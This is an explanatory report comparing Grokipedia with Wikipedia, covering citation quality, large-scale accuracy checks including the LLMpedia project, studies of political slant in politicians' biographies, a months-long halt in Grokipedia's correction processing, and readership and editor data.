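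Defenders of model-written encyclopedias can reply that copying was a shortcut. A model can read the same papers, records and news reports as an editor and write from those. Paid journalists, scientists and officials write most of these sources, so an encyclopedia based on them does not necessarily depend on volunteers.

Grokipedia uses original documents more than Wikipedia, whose editors prefer secondary sources such as news reports. Of the 100 websites Grokipedia cited most at launch, 19 were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's top 100. But Grokipedia also cited low-quality sources more often. Sites that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable received 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's, and 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one site on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's.

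These ratings partly measure how well Grok's choices match Wikipedia editors' opinions, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia's paid data service. However, ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result. Sites of very low credibility made up three times as large a share of Grok's citations as of Wikipedia's, but still only 0.03%.

A larger comparison by Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), first published as *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, eventually covered 17,790 pairs of articles. Grokipedia's articles were longer but had fewer references per 1,000 words, according to Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources in all, which is compatible with this result because its articles are so much longer.

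A citation helps only if the article represents its source correctly. Bill Adair, a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about himself. Wikipedia's had about 700 words and no errors, but it dwelt on trivial events and left out criticism of his work. Grokipedia's had about 5,600 words and included details from little-known websites that Wikipedia lacked. It also had 32 errors, only seven of which seemed to be pure invention. A second Grokipedia article attributed his journalism career to a baseball coach with the same name.

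Other errors come from bad sources. Grokipedia's original entry on the researcher Renée DiResta claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The claim was false, as DiResta explains in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Grok had repeated a published accusation.

### Checking a million articles

Saeed and Razniewski measured accuracy on a much larger scale. Their project, LLMpedia, has about 1.3 million articles. GPT-5 mini wrote roughly a million of them, taking new subjects from the links in its earlier articles. To check an article, another model extracts up to ten factual claims and labels each one as supported by Wikipedia's article on the subject, contradicted by it, or impossible to decide from it. A person who reviewed a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them.

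For a comparison with Grokipedia, they used 1,000 of the subjects that Wikipedia's editors have edited most.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that Wikipedia supports | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Claims that Wikipedia contradicts | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Claims that Wikipedia cannot settle | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Claims that other vetted websites support | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

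A small model working from memory did better than Grokipedia, which had Wikipedia's text to draw on. Length probably explains part of the gap, since longer articles contain more minor details that Wikipedia leaves out, some of which are true. The method also treats Wikipedia as correct, so it would count a correction of Wikipedia as an error.

The low rates of contradiction may understate Grokipedia's errors. If Adair's article contained one factual claim for every ten words, it would have about 560 claims, and its 32 errors would be 5.7% of them, three times Grokipedia's rate in the table. This is only one article, and its subject is far from the most edited, but Adair could recognise mistakes on points that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

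Articles on less famous subjects are harder to check. In a random sample of GPT-5 mini's articles, Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of the subjects. For those subjects, it supported 68.4% of the articles' claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the rest, so the model's accuracy on them could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Three different models that started from the same subject also covered very different subjects, with only 7.3% common to all three.

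GPT-5 mini is a small model, and Grok wrote many of Grokipedia's current articles months ago, so the best models of late 2026 could probably do better than these results, especially with access to a library. Attempting to write an encyclopedia this way has become cheap, since generating LLMpedia cost only about $3,500.

### Political slant

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested Musk's claim that Grokipedia is less biased than Wikipedia by asking four AI models to rate articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, usually in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and Wikipedia's to those from socially liberal ones, so Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some support.

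The percentages depend heavily on which model is judging. Claude rated only 25% of the articles neutral, while the Chinese model DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. But all four models, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, rated it more biased than Wikipedia.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a different method to measure political lean in biographies of American politicians. For each sentence, a program estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans. For 590 Democrats, the average lean was almost the same in both encyclopedias.

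The researchers then compared lean with each politician's voting record in Congress, scored on a standard left-to-right scale. In November, across 1,022 politicians, a one-point increase on that scale went with a rise in lean of 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia. Two politicians half a point apart would therefore differ in lean by about 0.22 on Grokipedia and 0.11 on Wikipedia. Grokipedia thus moves conservatives' biographies to the right and those of the most liberal politicians to the left, perhaps because Grok writes about each politician as a supporter would.

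The program cannot distinguish an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's opinions. It rated a sentence calling Mike DeWine, Ohio's Republican governor, "a longstanding pro-life advocate" as almost certainly showing the author's support for conservatives, though the phrase may simply be a fair description of him. Part of the difference could therefore come from Grokipedia mentioning politicians' opinions more often. The result held for the articles closest in length to Wikipedia's, so length alone doesn't explain it.

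Instructions can also change a model's slant with little effect on its accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski told models to write as a neutral scientist, a left-leaning author or a conservative. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning version used more words such as "plunder", and the conservative version included more about development. Accuracy differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok* argues that AI treats a topic much more consistently across many pages than people do. That consistency is useful if the treatment is fair, but it also lets one company's instructions slant thousands of articles at once.

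### Five months without corrections

Grokipedia's quick decisions had advantages over Wikipedia's discussions. Before April 2026, Grok approved 76.5% of suggested factual corrections. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rules bar Adair from editing his own biography, so he has to hope that an editor will improve it.

DiResta and Robertson noticed that Grokipedia's article on SpaceX still didn't mention the company's stock market launch of 12 June, although several readers had suggested adding it. They examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions on suggested edits after late April, with 13,002 suggestions still waiting. About 480 archived pages had not changed either, and xAI had announced nothing. The public log was also unreliable, because a mass rewrite in March had relabelled some accepted suggestions as rejected.

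CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was checking entries and processing suggestions again. The five-month gap is weak evidence of what the model can do, since xAI could presumably have kept it running, but it does show a risk of relying on one operator. When ClueBot NG broke down in 2011, Wikipedia's editors still reverted vandalism, though more slowly. Grokipedia's readers could see its mistakes but had no way to fix them.

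### Whether readers or editors moved

Grokipedia grew quickly in articles but not in readers.

| | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in English, late 2025 | 885,279 | over 7 million |
| Articles in English, 2026 | over 6 million (August) | 7.27 million (November) |
| Monthly readership | 6.7 million visits (June 2026) | about 7.1 billion page views, English edition (October 2025) |
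| Citations by AI systems, as of March 2026 | about 356,000 | about 25 million |

Even if each visit covered ten pages, Grokipedia would have had less than 1% of English Wikipedia's page views in June. It averaged about 220,000 visits a day that month, roughly a ninth of the peak of more than two million on the day after the launch, and traffic fell sharply again between August and September. Grokipedia's own counter shows over 83 million views of its article on Barack Obama, more than the whole site would have received in nine months at June's rate, so the counter probably includes many visits by programs.

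Grokipedia therefore cannot explain much of Wikipedia's recent loss of readers, most of which also came before Grokipedia launched. For now, it is not a serious competitor for readers.

Grokipedia may even have brought Wikipedia some attention. The economists Tin Cheuk Leung and Koleman Strumpf, whose study Bayer and Mitchsavl reviewed, examined 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, of which about 170,000 had a counterpart on Grokipedia at launch. They used difference-in-differences to compare these with similar biographies that had no counterpart. Over the next three weeks, views and edits both rose on the pages Grokipedia had covered, relative to the matched pages. Edits rose most where the two versions differed most, possibly because people used Grokipedia to find things to add or dispute.

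Three weeks of heavy publicity are a poor guide to the long run. Grokipedia now has millions more articles and probably leaves out few comparable biographies, which would make the study hard to repeat.

There is also no good evidence that editors moved from Wikipedia to Grokipedia. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared contributors to the same pages on each site and found a weak correlation of 0.18 in their patterns of activity. This suggests partly separate communities, but the data cover only a short period after Grokipedia began taking suggestions.

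Grokipedia acquired volunteers of its own. In DiResta and Robertson's sample, people submitted about 95,000 suggestions. More than half of the contributors made only one, while 13 people made 42.6% of the total, and the busiest proposed over 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages. These volunteers have no say over the rules, and the company may ignore the mistakes they find. By comparison, the 30,000 regular editors of English Wikipedia make at least 180,000 edits a month, almost twice the number of human suggestions in the whole sample.

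Grokipedia may compete with Wikipedia more effectively as a source for chatbots than as a site for readers. AI systems cited it about once for every 70 times they cited Wikipedia, and its share of citations was much larger than its share of readers. If chatbots cited it more often, some people who now follow a link to Wikipedia would instead arrive at a page they cannot edit.
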